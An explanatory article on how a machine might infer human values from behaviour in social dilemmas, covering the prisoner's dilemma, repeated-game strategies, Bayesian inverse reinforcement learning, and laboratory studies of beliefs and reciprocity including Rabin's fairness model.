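# Learning human values from behaviour in social dilemmas

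## What is the problem of learning values from behaviour in social dilemmas?

Value learning means having a machine infer what people care about from evidence such as their choices. A social dilemma is a situation where each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. People face social dilemmas at work, on the road and at home, so a machine that learns values by watching people will often observe behaviour in these situations.

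Suppose two neighbours share a well, and through a dry summer each draws only a fair share, though either could take more. They may care about each other, or each may be indifferent to the other and hold back only because the other would notice the falling water level and start pumping freely the next day. Both explanations fit a complete record of the water drawn, but they lead to different predictions once circumstances change. If one neighbour breaks a leg and can no longer reach the well, a neighbour who cares will bring water over, while one who only feared retaliation no longer has a reason to hold back. A machine acting on the neighbours' behalf would need to know which motive they had.

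### The prisoner's dilemma and four other games

Game theorists study situations like the well with a two-person game called the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number goes to the first player and the second to the second player.

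| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the first player a higher payoff either way, and the same is true for the second. Two players who each want only the highest payoff for themselves therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each player an average of 2.5 a round, which is still less than the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

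These payoffs count only what the players materially receive, such as litres of water or dollars. Formal game theory uses a broader sense, in which a payoff stands for everything a player prefers. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers, that under the formal definition a player can be perfectly rational while giving up money to benefit someone else. The material sense suits the case of the well because the observer is trying to find out how the neighbours feel about each other.

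Experimenters also use four other games, all of which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes.

In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among everyone, whether or not they paid in. In a group of four, each dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, so keeping the money is always better for the individual. Yet if all four pay in $10 each, each receives $20.

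In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

In the dictator game, one player decides how much to keep and how much to give, and the other cannot refuse.

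In the trust game, a trustor decides how much money to send to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three. The trustee then decides how much to send back. If the trustor sends $10, for example, the trustee receives $30 and may return half of it or nothing.

Strictly speaking, the ultimatum and dictator games are bargaining or division problems, not social dilemmas, because generosity in them does not increase the total payoff, but the contrast between them is still useful here. A proposer who offers $4 out of $10 in the ultimatum game may be generous, or may fear that the other player will reject anything less. In the dictator game the other player cannot refuse, so fear of rejection cannot explain the same offer.

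### Strategies for repeated play

The neighbours at the well meet every day, so a repeated game models their dealings better than a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated game, the same people play the same game many times and can react to earlier moves. Usually the players do not know which round will be the last. Theorists express this with a continuation probability, δ, which is the chance that another round follows.

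In a repeated game, a player's strategy is a plan for what to do after every possible history of play, including histories that never occur. For example, a neighbour's strategy includes what they would do after catching the other neighbour stealing water, even if nobody ever steals any.

Four strategies come up often in work on the subject. A player who follows *always cooperate* or *always defect* makes the same move in every round, whatever the partner does. A player following *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A player following *grim trigger* cooperates until the partner defects, then defects in every later round. John Nash described grim trigger in his comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's work. The table shows each strategy's moves against a partner who defects only in round two (C stands for cooperate, D for defect).

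| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |

Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce different moves here only because the partner defected in round two. If the partner had cooperated throughout, all three would have produced five cooperative moves.

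### Inferring a reward from choices

One reason to have a machine learn values from behaviour is that people find it hard to write their aims down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. A good driver balances speed against safety and comfort, but would struggle to state exactly how much of one to give up for another. The driver can instead drive while a machine observes. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes the broader plan, which is to observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to make the world better by those preferences. Christiano considers it a major advantage that researchers can start building such systems now.

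The best-known technique for the middle step is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning instead computes which reward function would make observed behaviour the best available, or nearly so. Ng and Russell (2000) gave an early formal treatment of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and noted that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

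A choice that involves only one person shows how the method works. Every morning, a woman who lives alone fetches water from one of two springs that nobody else uses. The near spring is five minutes away and cloudy, and the far one is twenty minutes away and clear.

The machine starts with a set of candidate rewards. Suppose there are only two, to keep the arithmetic short. Under the first, she mainly wants to save effort, so the near spring is worth 2 to her and the far spring 1. Under the second, she mainly wants clean water, so the near spring is worth 1 and the far spring 2. Before observing any of her behaviour, the machine assigns each candidate a probability of one half.

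Next it needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The obvious rule, that she always picks the better option, is too strict: one careless morning would rule out the correct candidate for good. Researchers therefore commonly use a noisy-choice rule, also called the Boltzmann or softmax rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all options

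β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the better one. With β = 1, a woman who wants clean water goes to the far spring on 73% of mornings, and a woman who wants to save effort goes there on 27%.

Last, the machine updates on what she does. If she walks to the far spring on the first morning, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the clean-water candidate from 50% to 73%. A second such walk raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. If she goes to the near spring on the fourth morning, it drops back to 88%. Ramachandran and Amir worked out the general form of this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combining prior knowledge with a person's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

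The same steps apply when a choice has later consequences. If the path to the far spring sometimes floods, the value of setting out depends on the chance of coming home with an empty bucket. The machine therefore needs the probability of a flood as well as the candidate rewards. In the standard formulation, the researcher supplies this information as the "dynamics" of the world, which are the fixed probabilities of each outcome for each action in each situation.

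Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects to treating the output of such a calculation as a person's values, because the standard concept of preference is a black box that links situations to decisions and leaves out the reasons. Sotala's examples include a test in which children receive the treats from whichever tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats even though they understand the rule, and a machine that assumed their choices reflected their preferences would conclude that they prefer fewer. Leaving out the reasons is a minor problem in the case of the springs, where it hardly matters whether the woman loves clear water or hates cloudy water, but a serious one in the case of the two neighbours, where the observer wants to know the reason for the choice.

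### When the surroundings react

The one-person method assumes that the rest of the world responds to a person's actions only according to rules fixed in advance. A flood, for example, does not come because the woman took too much water the day before. In a social dilemma, the rest of the world includes another person who reacts to what the first one does, and people choose with that reaction in mind.

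The well example shows how the one-person method can go wrong. Suppose the candidate rewards differ in the altruism weight λ, which is how much a person values another's payoff relative to their own. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses a weight of this kind, where 0 means pure self-interest, 1 means valuing others' welfare as much as one's own, and negative numbers mean wanting to harm others. The machine sees that the second neighbour has cooperated every day and treats this as a fixed fact about the world. On that assumption, the first neighbour gives up 2 a day by cooperating (3 instead of 5) and the second neighbour gains 3 (3 instead of 0), so cooperating is the better choice only for someone whose λ is above two-thirds.

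Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, a purely self-interested person facing a partner who is certain to cooperate would cooperate on about 12% of days, and an altruist with λ = 1 on about 73%. Each day of cooperation therefore multiplies the odds that the neighbour is an altruist by about six. If the machine initially treats the two candidates as equally likely, those odds reach roughly 75 million to one after ten days of cooperation.

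Yet the neighbour may be entirely self-interested. If the neighbour believes that the other person follows tit-for-tat and that their dealings have no known end, cooperating is the selfish choice. Over the first five days, steady cooperation brings 15, while steady defection brings 5 on the first day and 1 on each of the next four, for a total of 9. A person at another well might have exactly the same values but believe that the neighbour there will always defect. Over five days, cooperating would bring this person nothing and defecting would bring 5, so this person defects. The machine would label the first person kind and the second selfish, although they differ only in their beliefs. The second person might also take only a fair share if they trusted their neighbour to do the same.

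Could the machine simply add the neighbour's reaction to the scenery? If it knew that the neighbour followed tit-for-tat, it could write this down as one more rule of the world, that a defection today brings a defection tomorrow, and then proceed as it did with the springs. But what drives a person's choice is what that person *believes* the neighbour would do, and the belief may be wrong. Nor can the machine easily read the neighbour's strategy off the record, because a neighbour whom nobody provokes never has occasion to retaliate. And the neighbour is also choosing with the first person's reactions in mind, so the machine cannot settle one person's behaviour first and then use it to explain the other's. (People may also behave differently because a machine is watching, which is a further complication.)

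Researchers who extend inverse reinforcement learning to several people start from this difficulty. Villin and Dimitrakakis call it dangerously simplistic to assume that a person's actions directly reflect that person's own rewards, since the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, observe that behaviour depends both on a person's own reward and on how the others behave, so that a reward which explains someone's conduct perfectly in one interaction may fail to predict it once the other side changes strategy. Their version of the noisy-choice rule takes account of this by averaging the value of each move over the other player's possible moves:

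value of my move = sum, over the other's moves, of (probability of that move × my reward from the pair of moves)

In their model, one player commits to a policy first and the other responds to it, so the responding player's probabilities are correct by assumption. The neighbours at the well have to rely on their beliefs about each other, which may be wrong. An observer has only a record of the water they drew, and must infer what they value from choices that also depend on those beliefs.

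## Why does cooperation in repeated dealings depend on what people expect of each other?

Expectations matter even between purely selfish people. Suppose both neighbours at the well have an altruism weight of 0 and face the same prisoner's dilemma every day. Either may still find it worthwhile to cooperate, depending on the payoffs, how likely they are to meet again and what each expects the other to do.

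### When cooperation pays a selfish player

Only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter here, so we can rescale them until mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. In the neighbours' game the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 2 gives:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 2 |
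| **First player defects** | 2, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Two numbers now describe the game. The gain g is the extra amount a player gets by defecting on a partner who cooperates, here 2 − 1 = 1. The loss ℓ is how much less a player gets by cooperating with a partner who defects than by defecting too, here 0.5.

Now let the first neighbour be certain that the second follows grim trigger, and so will never cooperate again after a defection. If the first neighbour keeps cooperating, each round brings 1. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). Defecting today brings 1 + g today and 0 from then on. Cooperation therefore pays if

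1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If there is a 90% chance of another round each time, cooperating earns 10 on average and defecting earns 2. If the chance is 30%, cooperating earns about 1.4 and defecting still earns 2. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change which choice is better, because a player who reaches the tenth round faces the same comparison as in the first.

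That last step fails if the players know when the game will end. If the neighbours know that the well closes for good on Saturday, neither has anything to lose by defecting that day. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate on Friday either, because cooperating then won't be rewarded on Saturday. The same argument applies to every earlier day. Two selfish players who both reason this way, and expect each other to, never cooperate.

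The partner's strategy also matters, even among strategies that start by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and then return to mutual cooperation. The player gains 1 by defecting and loses 1.5 in the next round (−0.5 instead of 1), so comes out ahead whenever δ is below two-thirds. At δ = 0.6, a selfish neighbour would therefore always cooperate with a partner who never forgives a defection, but would take advantage of one who plays tit-for-tat.

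### Adding doubt about the partner

The neighbour does not know the partner's strategy. Suppose the partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. The neighbour chooses between the same two strategies, and the table gives the neighbour's expected total for each.

| | Partner follows grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour follows grim trigger** | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
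| **Neighbour always defects** | 1 + g | 0 |

The −ℓ appears only once because a neighbour following grim trigger cooperates in the first round, suffers the loss, and defects from then on. Weighting each column by its probability, grim trigger is at least as good as always defecting if

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

Collecting the terms in p gives the lowest belief at which cooperation is worthwhile:

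p* = ℓ / (1/(1 − δ) − 1 − g + ℓ).

The formula applies when δ is at least g/(1 + g). Below that, no belief makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. For the neighbours' game, with g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, it gives these values:

| Continuation probability δ | Lowest belief p* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |

At δ = 0.5, the neighbour does better by defecting unless certain that the partner will cooperate. At δ = 0.9, a 6% chance that the partner will cooperate is enough to justify cooperating, because the neighbour risks losing 0.5 once for a chance to earn 10 instead of 2.

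Between those extremes, a modest difference in belief is enough to reverse the choice. Take two selfish people at different wells, both with δ = 0.75. One thinks there is a 30% chance that their partner follows grim trigger, so they cooperate, because cooperating is worth 0.85 on average and defecting 0.6. The other puts the chance at 10%, which lowers the average value of cooperating to −0.05 and of defecting to 0.2, so they defect.

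Real partners have more than two strategies, so p* is best treated as a rough measure of how much people can doubt each other and still cooperate. When p* is low, even quite suspicious people will find cooperation worth trying.

### Why cooperation and defection can both last

When the neighbours play repeatedly and δ is high enough, mutual defection is no longer the only Nash equilibrium. At δ = 0.75 the two strategies give these expected totals:

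| | Second follows grim trigger | Second always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First follows grim trigger** | 4, 4 | −0.5, 2 |
| **First always defects** | 2, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If each player expects the other to follow grim trigger, neither gains by switching, since 4 is more than 2. The same is true if each expects the other always to defect, since 0 is more than −0.5. Both pairs of strategies are therefore equilibria, although both players prefer the first. The folk theorem, a much more general result, shows that if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of payoffs that gives each of them more than they could guarantee alone can arise in equilibrium.

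The outcome therefore depends on what the players expect of each other, even when their payoffs and selfishness are fixed. These expectations tend to be self-fulfilling. Two villages with identical wells and equally selfish people could stay at opposite outcomes for years. In one, neighbours expect restraint, so they show it and see it returned. In the other, they expect theft, so they take what they can and their neighbours do the same. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation among people who may be altruistic also depends on what they believe about each other's altruism.

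### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters reproduce the uncertain future by having a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. When it stops, each subject starts a new repeated game, or match, usually with a different partner. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools the raw data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, some of which included one-round games for comparison. The data cover 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Papers co-written by one or both economists supplied 73% of the subjects, but the main results also hold in other people's data.

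In the earliest experiments, which Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan published in 1978, raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Those subjects played a single match at each value of δ, against a pre-programmed opponent. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the newer data to estimate what share of people would cooperate in the first round with the same payoffs (g = ℓ = 0.5) after more practice. The table gives their estimates.

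| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate only slightly more when a relationship will probably last than when it will probably end at once. By the fifteenth match the difference has grown from 13 to 61 percentage points, because cooperation rises when δ is high and falls when δ is low. Fewer than half of the subjects played that many matches, so the bottom row is less certain. Someone's first few dealings in a new setting are therefore a poor guide to how they will behave once they understand it.

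Experienced players also cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium for selfish players. In the seventh match, 49% cooperated in the first round when δ was above the threshold g/(1 + g), and 14% when it was below. But 49% is far from everyone, and the average hides enormous variation. The threshold ignores ℓ, the cost of trusting the wrong person, and ℓ turns out to matter. Four sets of payoffs in the pooled data share δ = 0.75 and g = 1, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in all of them, and they differ only in ℓ:

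| Loss ℓ | Lowest belief p* | Cooperated in the first round of the seventh match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0% |

The second row is the neighbours' own game. These groups played in different laboratories, and only 20 people faced the loss of 8, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But in the rest of the data, too, people cooperate less when ℓ is larger, after controlling for g and δ. If people were sure their partners would cooperate, ℓ would make no difference, because they would not expect to suffer that loss.

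Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when p* is at most 0.5, meaning that someone who thinks their partner is equally likely to follow either strategy would cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation could be an equilibrium but was not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. When it was risk dominant, 56% cooperated in the first round of the seventh match, though the rate varied widely. Cooperation became very common only when p* was very small. For example, 86% cooperated at δ = 0.875 and g = ℓ = 1/3, where p* is about 0.05.

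Experience with one partner also affected how people treated the next. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round if their previous partner had done so. Their new partner was almost always a different person, so retaliation or gratitude towards a particular person cannot easily explain this. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that subjects were revising their estimate of how many people in the room would cooperate. If so, someone whose belief starts near p* could become a steady cooperator or a steady defector depending on how their first few partners behave.

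### Removing the doubt

Pooled data can show that people cooperate less when doubt about the other player makes cooperating riskier, but it can't quite show that doubt is the cause. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues examined this in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* by changing how much doubt players had while keeping the payoffs the same. They chose a game in which selfish players could sustain cooperation but would need a lot of confidence in each other to attempt it. When subjects couldn't communicate, the rate of continuing cooperation was below 1%. When they could exchange free-form messages before the game, 95% cooperated at the start and the rate of continuing cooperation was 80%.

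Talking might also have made people like each other, changing what they wanted instead of what they expected. To check this, the experimenters let another group talk before a game with a continuation probability so low that selfish players could barely sustain cooperation, if at all. Communication did not produce lasting cooperation in that game, although it should have helped there too if messages worked mainly by creating goodwill. The result fits better with the idea that talking lets people coordinate on cooperation when it is already in their interest.

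Boczoń and colleagues also varied the number of players. Suppose cooperation in a group of four succeeds only if all four take part. A player who thinks each of the other three is 60% likely to cooperate, independently of the rest, should expect all three to do so only 22% of the time. A selfish player therefore has more reason to doubt that everyone will cooperate in a larger group, even if their opinion of each individual is the same. Long-run cooperation was lower in larger groups, much as this calculation predicts. The researchers found similar long-run behaviour in learning algorithms of the kind that companies use to set prices, and concern for others can't explain it there because the algorithms have none.

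### Asking players what they expect

None of these experiments measured beliefs directly. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked 302 subjects to state their beliefs in every round of most matches. Half the sessions used a game with a fixed length of eight rounds. The other half used an open-ended game with a continuation probability of 7/8, so matches also lasted eight rounds on average. Both games had the same payoffs, with g = 1 and ℓ of about 1.4, which makes p* about 0.19 in the open-ended game.

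The experimenters did not mention beliefs during the first four matches, to avoid steering people's play. From the fifth match on, each subject chose a move and then, before seeing the partner's move, stated the chance from 0 to 100 that the partner had cooperated. More accurate guesses gave a higher chance of winning a small prize, under a formula that makes honest answers best whatever a person's attitude to risk. Asking for beliefs did not noticeably change how often people cooperated.

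Subjects' beliefs were accurate on average. Their average estimate of the chance of cooperation was within one percentage point of the actual rate over all eight rounds of the fixed-length game, and within two over the first eight rounds of the open-ended game. Subjects who cooperated in the first round while the other player defected lowered their estimate for the second round by more than 40 points on average.

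Even experienced players made some errors in predicting how often others would cooperate. In the open-ended game, they began too pessimistic, underestimating first-round cooperation by 11 percentage points. In the fixed-length game, they were too optimistic near the end, overestimating cooperation in the seventh round by 9.5 points. That optimism helps explain why people cooperate in the fixed-length game, even though reasoning backward from the last round implies that selfish players never should. If others are likely to keep cooperating until the seventh round, it makes sense to keep cooperating until the sixth. The experimenters estimated that 80% of subjects in the fixed-length game held beliefs whose best response was more cooperative than the strategy that would actually have earned the most. An observer who saw only the moves could easily mistake their cooperation for generosity.

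The contrast is clearest among pairs who had both cooperated in each of the first seven rounds. In the fixed-length game, where both players knew that the eighth round was the last, they put the chance that their partner would cooperate again below 60%. In the open-ended game, they put it above 95% after the same seven rounds. The partners had behaved the same way in both games, so a belief in their kindness would not explain the difference. Subjects seem to have understood that much of the cooperation depended on the prospect of future rounds, and they were right, because cooperation collapsed at the end of the fixed-length game and continued in the open-ended one.

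### Different strategies, different beliefs

A series of forecasts can show what someone thinks the partner's whole strategy is, which a forecast for one round cannot. Aoyagi and colleagues illustrate their method with a player who considers only three possible strategies for the partner: always cooperate, always defect and grim trigger. The player is at first 60% confident that the partner will cooperate, and so gives a 40% chance to always defect, the only one of the three that starts with a defection. The player then defects while the partner cooperates, which rules out always defect, and the player's confidence that the partner will cooperate in the next round drops to 10%. A partner who always cooperates would cooperate again, but a partner on grim trigger would now defect. The player must therefore have initially given always cooperate 10% of the remaining 60%, or 6% overall, and grim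 trigger the other 54%.

The researchers applied this reasoning to ten strategies. They used each subject's moves to work out which strategy the subject was probably following, then used the stated beliefs to estimate what the subjects in each strategy group thought others were doing. The table gives the results for four groups in the open-ended game. The rest of each group's belief is spread over other strategies, mostly more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

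| Group's own strategy | Estimated share of subjects | Belief in always cooperate | Belief in tit-for-tat | Belief in grim trigger | Belief in always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 36% | 0% | 25% | 28% | 8% |
| Grim trigger | 18% | 0% | 13% | 80% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 11% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Always defect | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

People playing the same game in the same room for the same money expected very different things of one another. Those who always defected expected everyone else to do the same, but only about 9% did. These differences persisted as people gained experience, partly because someone who wrongly thinks that most people follow grim trigger rarely sees a defection that would test that belief.

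Most subjects chose sensibly given their beliefs. About 84% of subjects in the open-ended game followed tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a forgiving version of either, or always defect. If each group's beliefs were right, its strategy earned nearly as much as any of the ten strategies could have. The defectors were not necessarily greedier than the others, because defecting is the best reply to partners who always defect.

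The people who always cooperated were the exception. They expected most others to cooperate no matter what, and a selfish person who believes that should defect every time. Their strategy was the worst of the ten for their own earnings, and the researchers suggest that concern for other people's payoffs could explain why they chose it. The researchers placed only about 5% of the subjects in this game in this group, so the estimate of its beliefs is based on a handful of people. Even so, the group shows why it is useful to know people's beliefs, since a long run of cooperation needs special explanation only if the person doesn't expect retaliation for defecting.

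People's choices may also have shaped the beliefs they stated, so these results don't necessarily show beliefs producing behaviour. People tend to assume that others are like themselves, and most groups in the experiment overestimated how many others shared their strategy. Someone might decide to defect for another reason and then assume that everybody else would too. Subjects also stated each belief just after choosing their move, which could encourage them to state beliefs that justified it. The large shifts in belief after a defection, and in the last round of the fixed-length game, are hard to explain only by people assuming that others would act as they did, but this objection may partly explain the beliefs that people brought to the first round.

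### A check with beliefs stated before any contact

Gill and Rosokha (2020), in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had 394 students at Purdue University each play 25 matches with δ = 0.75. At the start of a match, a student picked one of ten complete strategies, and a computer played it against the partner's choice. In the first match, before any contact with the other players, students also estimated what share of people would choose each strategy. They made these estimates again in the last match, and the experimenters paid them according to their accuracy both times.

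The experiment had three versions, which paid each player 32, 40 or 48 points for mutual cooperation. Selfish players could sustain cooperation in all three, but they needed very different amounts of confidence to do so. By the formula above, p* is 0.81, 0.27 and 0.16 respectively. In the first match, 68% of students in the lowest-paying version chose a strategy that opens with defection, compared with 30% in the highest-paying one. Average beliefs matched these choices fairly well, although students in the lowest-paying version overestimated cooperation.

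Picking the best of ten strategies on a first attempt is hard. Only about a quarter of the students chose the one that was best given their beliefs, though half came within 3.15% of the most they could expect to earn. This is weaker evidence that people choose sensibly than Aoyagi and colleagues found, but the subjects in that study had already played several matches.

Students who began more optimistic went on to cooperate more. Among those who made the same opening move in the first match, a student who expected 10 percentage points more cooperation from others was about 3.5 points more likely to open with cooperation in later matches, after allowing for personality and experience. Because stated beliefs helped predict choices many matches later, they were probably not just excuses for choices already made. Students who met more cooperative partners became more optimistic, and by the last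 match expectations had become more accurate in all three versions.

Students who scored high on trust in a personality questionnaire cooperated more on average and were more optimistic by the end, but Gill and Rosokha found no sign of either difference in the first match. The differences developed because trusting students reacted more strongly to partners who cooperated, while distrustful students reacted more strongly to partners who did not. Trust therefore affected cooperation at least partly by changing what students learned to expect.

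Gill and Rosokha (2026) later used the same data in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* to find out how many steps ahead people reason about each other. They could not do this from the choices alone. One student might always defect because they believe other people pick their strategies at random, and another because they believe everyone else will always defect. Both make the same moves, and only their stated beliefs show the difference.

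## Is reciprocity a strategy or something people value for its own sake?

Knowing what someone believes does not settle why they cooperate. Suppose the first neighbour at the well follows tit-for-tat and correctly believes that the second does too. The first neighbour may want to make sure there is water tomorrow, or may think it right to show restraint towards someone who has shown it. Either way, they would give the same answers to questions about what they expect.

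### Four explanations for tit-for-tat

In strategic reciprocity, people return good for good and harm for harm because doing so benefits them later. A neighbour with this motive cares only about their own water, and stops cooperating once too little time remains for them to benefit from it.

Alternatively, the neighbour may have a fixed altruism weight λ, giving the other's water the same weight however the other behaves. In a one-shot game, played only once, such a person does not look like a reciprocator. With the neighbours' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile only if λ is above two-thirds. Cooperating with a defector lowers the person's own payoff by only 1 and raises the other's by 4, so it is worthwhile if λ is above a quarter. Someone with λ = 0.5 would therefore cooperate with a defector and defect on a cooperator. No fixed weight would make a person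 cooperate with a cooperator and defect on a defector, as tit-for-tat requires.

Intrinsic reciprocity means returning good for good and harm for harm even when there is nothing to gain by it. A neighbour who reciprocates in this way would still leave a fair share of the water for a considerate partner on the day before the well closes, and might go to some trouble to retaliate against an inconsiderate one.

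The last explanation is confusion. Someone may cooperate because they misunderstand the game's payoffs, for example by thinking their contribution will prompt others to contribute in the same round.

These explanations lead to different behaviour when there is no future, or when nobody benefits from the person's kindness:

| Explanation | One-shot game with a person | Known last round with a person | One-shot game with a computer |
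|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic reciprocity | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Fixed altruism weight above two-thirds | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Strong intrinsic reciprocity | Cooperates if confident that the partner will | Cooperates if confident that the partner will | Defects |
| Confusion | May cooperate | May cooperate, but less with experience | Cooperates about as often as with a person |

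The last column applies only to a single round. Over many rounds, cooperating with a computer that retaliates can earn more money, so people with any of these motives may cooperate.

### Rabin's model of kindness

*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) models intrinsic reciprocity mathematically. Some of the evidence for this kind of reciprocity came from one-shot ultimatum games, where some responders reject low offers. There are no later offers to influence, so a strategic reciprocator would accept. An altruist would also accept, because rejecting the offer hurts both players. Someone who wants to punish a mean proposer might reject it.

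Rabin begins by measuring how kind a move is, taking as given what the player thinks the other is doing:

kindness = (payoff the move gives the other − fair payoff) ÷ (highest payoff the player could give − lowest payoff the player could give)

The fair payoff is halfway between the most and the least that the player could give the other, leaving out wasteful options that hurt one player without helping the other. If the player cannot affect the other's payoff, kindness is 0.

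In the neighbours' game, a player whose partner cooperates can give the partner 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The fair payoff is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5 and defecting has a kindness of −0.5. If the partner defects, the player can give them 5 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and the fair payoff is 3. Cooperating then has a kindness of (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5, and defecting still has a kindness of −0.5.

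The player wants both money and a fitting response to the other's kindness:

value = own payoff + k × (kindness expected from the other) × (1 + own kindness)

Here k is the weight on kindness. Rabin leaves it out and varies the size of the payoffs instead, which has the same effect on choices. Because the formula multiplies the two kindness terms, a player gains by returning the kindness or unkindness they expect from the other player.

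Someone who expects the partner to cooperate compares

- cooperating: 3 + k × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3 + 0.75k
- defecting: 5 + k × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 + 0.25k

Cooperating is at least as good if 0.5k ≥ 2, so if k is 4 or more. Someone who expects the partner to defect compares

- cooperating: 0 − k × 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.75k
- defecting: 1 − k × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 − 0.25k

and defecting is better whatever the value of k. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, worked through the same payoffs. They found that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the payoffs shrink to a quarter of their size or less, which is the same condition as k ≥ 4, and that mutual defection is always an equilibrium.

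For a person with k = 6, the values are:

| | Expects cooperation | Expects defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 7.5 | −4.5 |
| **Defects** | 6.5 | −0.5 |

This person wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect on a defector, even in a game that will never be repeated.

Doubt matters here too. If the person thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, the money lost by cooperating is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The partner's expected kindness is 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or p − 0.5. Cooperating is worthwhile if k(p − 0.5) ≥ 1 + p, which for k above 4 means

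p ≥ (1 + k/2) / (k − 1).

At k = 6, the person must be at least 80% sure that the partner will cooperate. The required confidence stays above 50% however large k becomes, because a partner who is as likely to defect as to cooperate is not, on balance, being kind. A selfish player in a long relationship can need much less confidence, only 6% in the neighbours' game at δ = 0.9. An intrinsic reciprocator may therefore be more cautious with a stranger than a selfish person is with a long-term partner.

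This makes last-round defections harder to interpret. In Aoyagi and colleagues' fixed-length game, players in pairs that had cooperated for seven rounds saw a less than 60% chance that their partner would cooperate again in the last round. With that much doubt and the neighbours' payoffs, even someone with k = 6 would defect.

### When expectations are part of what people value

A selfish player uses beliefs only to judge which move will bring the highest material payoff. Three litres of water are worth the same to that player no matter who provided them or why. For someone with Rabin's preferences, beliefs also change how much the water is worth. When k = 6, mutual cooperation with a willing partner is worth 7.5, although the material payoff is only 3.

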